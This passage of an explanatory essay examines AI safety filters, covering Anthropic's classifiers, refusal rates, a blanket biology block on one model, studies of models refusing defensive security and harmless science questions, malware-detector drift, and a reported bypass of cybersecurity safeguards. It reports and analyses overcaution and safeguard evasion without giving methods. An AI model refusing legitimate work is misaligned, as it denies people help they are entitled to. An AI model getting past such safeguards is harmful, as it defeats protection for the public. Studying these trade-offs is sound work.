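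Some of this improvement appeared before the module was trained. On four systems, the untrained module raised completion by 14.1 points on average but lowered blocking by 2.9. Training then added 9.8 points of completion and 9.2 of blocking. So training on both kinds of error did reduce both, but more than half of the gain in completion came from simply having a second model rewrite the agent's reasoning. With a comparison tool that could only block actions, GPT-5.5 blocked 99.9% of the disguised harm but completed only 18.2% of the authorized tasks.

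The averages also don't show that GPT-5.5's safety score over all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5% with the trained module. The training and test tasks came from separate sets built on the same plan, so the results are only weak evidence about unseen harms.

### What Anthropic's classifiers refuse

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the developers start with a written list of restricted and permitted content, called a constitution. The chemical part lists purifying restricted chemicals as restricted and explaining high-school chemistry as permitted. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and automated steps translate, reword and disguise them. The developers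 also add harmless text from contractors. They consider the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal.

With these classifiers, a Claude model refused more than 95% of attacks held out of training, compared with 14% without them. The attacks were new, but the constitution described the harm they were meant to cause. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. If 100 of those million requests were harmful, at most 2.6% of the extra refusals could be correct.

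*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that need much less compute than earlier versions. The new filters judge a reply together with the request that led to it, since a reply can look innocent by itself. They also work in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads activations the main model already computes. It checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a separate language model. For that traffic, the filter averages the two scores to make its decision.

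| System | Computing cost of the filter (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Request and reply judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop seems to predate the new design, which mainly reduced the cost.

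The 0.05% figure comes from a month when the filter ran on real traffic without blocking any requests. It counts every request the filter would have refused, rightly or wrongly, so the share of traffic wrongly refused can't be higher. At that rate, the filter would refuse 500 requests in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be right. That is a large improvement on fewer than one in a hundred, but still less than half.

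The robustness figures rest on small counts. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. If the final system were as weak as the last generation, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. So the final system is probably harder to get past, but luck could explain the difference.

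False alarms also affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If one request in 200 is about biology and all the refusals fall on those requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that 10% of biology requests are refused.

Judging the reply can also prevent false alarms. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, note that a filter that sees only the request has to treat a risky question as if the reply will be harmful, even though the model might well answer with a warning or a refusal. They trained a classifier for models that read images as well as text, using the model's internal states to predict whether its reply would be harmful. They report much less over-refusal with about the same protection. This relies on the model's own judgment being good, because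 the filter intervenes only when it predicts a harmful reply.

### Blocking most of a subject

Anthropic chose a much higher false alarm rate for Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 as the company's most capable generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards, which cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. This isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because sessions contain many requests. A filter that flags one request in 400 at random would interrupt about 5% of 20-request sessions. It would also interrupt 71% of 500-step agent tasks, so a rate that is tolerable in conversation can be a serious problem for agents.

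At first, Fable 5's filter flagged almost any question about biology, in effect blocking the subject by default. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was deliberate, because it let the company release the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise filter. Flagged requests went to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused, which made false alarms less disruptive for users.

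In August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the filter's constitution to describe in detail many harmless uses it should allow, then retrained the filter on newly generated data. Biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Patients with lab results and students with homework benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model still wasn't usable for professional research in biology. The company also checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends, but it gave no recall figure.

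A filter can raise fewer flags because its developer has loosened the rules, even if it has become no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Interventions fell partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, which it used to block.

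Outside tests suggest that false alarms have been a nuisance. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026) describes a question about a laboratory technique for removing human DNA from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four leading open models answered it. The refusal cost half as much as the cheapest full answer. This was a single question, but the author, a researcher, had also seen a single Claude Opus release refuse a basic question about DNA structure in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

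Security workers have had similar trouble. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. Both figures include vague answers, which the researchers counted as refusals. The models are from 2024, so the rates are out of date.

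One pattern in that study may be harder to fix. Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, but only 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claims of permission from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues consider this a failure to take authorization into account, but anyone can claim to be authorized, and attackers have a reason to. If attackers claim permission as often as defenders do, the claim doesn't help a model tell them apart, and if they claim it more often, it is a reason for suspicion.

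Checking who the user is can supply information that isn't in the text, which more training examples can't do. Anthropic now runs programs that give vetted security and life-science professionals access with looser filters. In these programs, whoever checks the applications has to tell good users from bad ones. A student or an independent researcher who doesn't get in still faces the ordinary filter.

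### Older records from network security and malware

Security researchers faced these problems long before chatbots existed. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few operators used anomaly detection against network intrusion, despite many years of research. Most systems in use looked for signatures of known attacks, so they learned from bad examples and permitted everything else.

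One reason, according to Sommer and Paxson, is that each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. Another is that normal network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities turn up constantly. A detector also flags unusual activity without showing whether it is an attack, which is what the operator needs to know. They also argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than things that don't. They recommended choosing a narrow task and a specific kind of attack to look for.

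Much of this applies to a novelty detector in a general assistant, as the false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations showed. Language models have far better features than the detectors of 2010, which should help with the variety of normal traffic. Those features help less with distinguishing harmful conversations from merely unusual ones.

Bad examples can also go out of date, as malware detection has long shown. Malware classifiers train on labeled harmful and harmless programs, much as safety filters train on labeled text. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues tested three malware classifiers on about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Earlier papers had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99, but researchers had often mixed apps from different years at random, so a classifier could train on malware newer than the apps it was tested on.

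Pendlebury and colleagues trained three classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of the following two years. The classifiers' average F1 scores over that period were 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64. The highest score came from a deep neural network, so a more flexible model didn't prevent the decline in performance.

They also objected to tests with an unrealistic share of malware, because F1 depends on the base rate. The filter from the start of this section has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate in every test, but its F1 score is 0.97 if half the test cases are harmful, 0.93 if a tenth are, and 0.02 if one in 10,000 is.

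Those classifiers were small and had no broad pretraining, and malware authors rewrite their programs to avoid detection. Most people who use an assistant aren't trying to evade anything, so a safety filter's recall on ordinary misuse may decline more slowly than 0.58 suggests. The malware comparison fits determined attackers better. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a general method of getting past the 2025 prototype of Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues later reported four such methods against a last-generation system, which testers had needed 27 hours on average to find. The prototype refused far more harmless traffic, which may have made it harder to beat, but attackers had also had time to learn.

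### Between the first new harm and the update

Companies usually respond to a new harm by collecting examples of it and retraining the filter. Until the new filter is running, the old one keeps letting the harm through. Suppose 10 requests a day involve the new harm, the company notices after 30 days, and retraining takes another 18. By then, 480 requests have got past the filter. Halving the retraining time would stop 90 of them, while halving the time it takes to notice would stop 150.

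Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a repair that took 18 days. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted access to it because of a report that Amazon researchers had got around its cybersecurity safeguards. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which weaker models could do as well. Anthropic had taken the model offline, so during the repair nobody could use the technique on it or use it for anything else.

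The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests in everyday programming. Quick repairs often have this effect because developers have many fresh examples of the attack but few of the harmless requests that most resemble it. Such repairs also take staff time. In the month before launch, Anthropic had moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

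Adding harmless exceptions takes time too. The biology update came 59 days after Fable 5's launch, though the model was offline for almost three weeks of that. Until then, people with harmless biology questions could still be blocked. Exceptions can also let harm through, because an attacker can disguise a harmful request as one of them. Qwen3Guard, for example, missed more indirect harmful requests after training on harmless prompts in the same style. A developer who adds exceptions therefore has to measure recall again, preferably on harmful requests in the same style as the exceptions.

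The research on malware included ways to reduce labeling. In active learning, experts label only the programs the classifier scores with the least confidence, and the classifier is retrained on those. Another option is to leave low-confidence programs unclassified until someone inspects them, which avoids some errors but adds inspection work. Both methods depend on new malware receiving low-confidence scores. The filter that passed the false playlist report would probably not have flagged it for labeling or inspection.

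Human reviewers can correct a filter's mistakes, but the work this takes depends on base rates. At two minutes per review, the 10,094 flags from the first example would take 336 hours, or about three and a half hours for every harmful request found. The 500 refusals per million from Anthropic's final system would take 17 hours. Users can't wait hours for a reply, so review mostly happens afterwards. Reviewers can then restore wrongly blocked access and supply training examples, but they can't undo an answer that someone has already received.

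Reviewing flags also can't reveal what the filter misses. Someone has to read traffic that passed, where a rare harm is hard to find. If one request in 100,000 involves a new kind of harm, a random sample of 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one case, and reading it takes another 333 hours. Reviewers need leads, such as complaints from users or reports from outside researchers. Anthropic has set up a program for security researchers to submit ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and said it was creating a team to watch for the most serious reports around the clock.

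Review also requires the company to keep records. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false alarms. Some of the independent evaluators withheld their test prompts because their prompts would be stored. The company later developed a system in which business customers store the data and do any human review themselves, which protects their privacy but adds to their work.

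A developer can also prepare for the gap by blocking more than seems necessary. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A new attack may then succeed only on requests that were probably harmless anyway, and Anthropic describes the technique in the Amazon report this way. The margin protects users from new variants of harms in subjects the developer already considers dangerous. It wouldn't have helped with the false playlist report, because nobody had thought of playlists as a dangerous subject.
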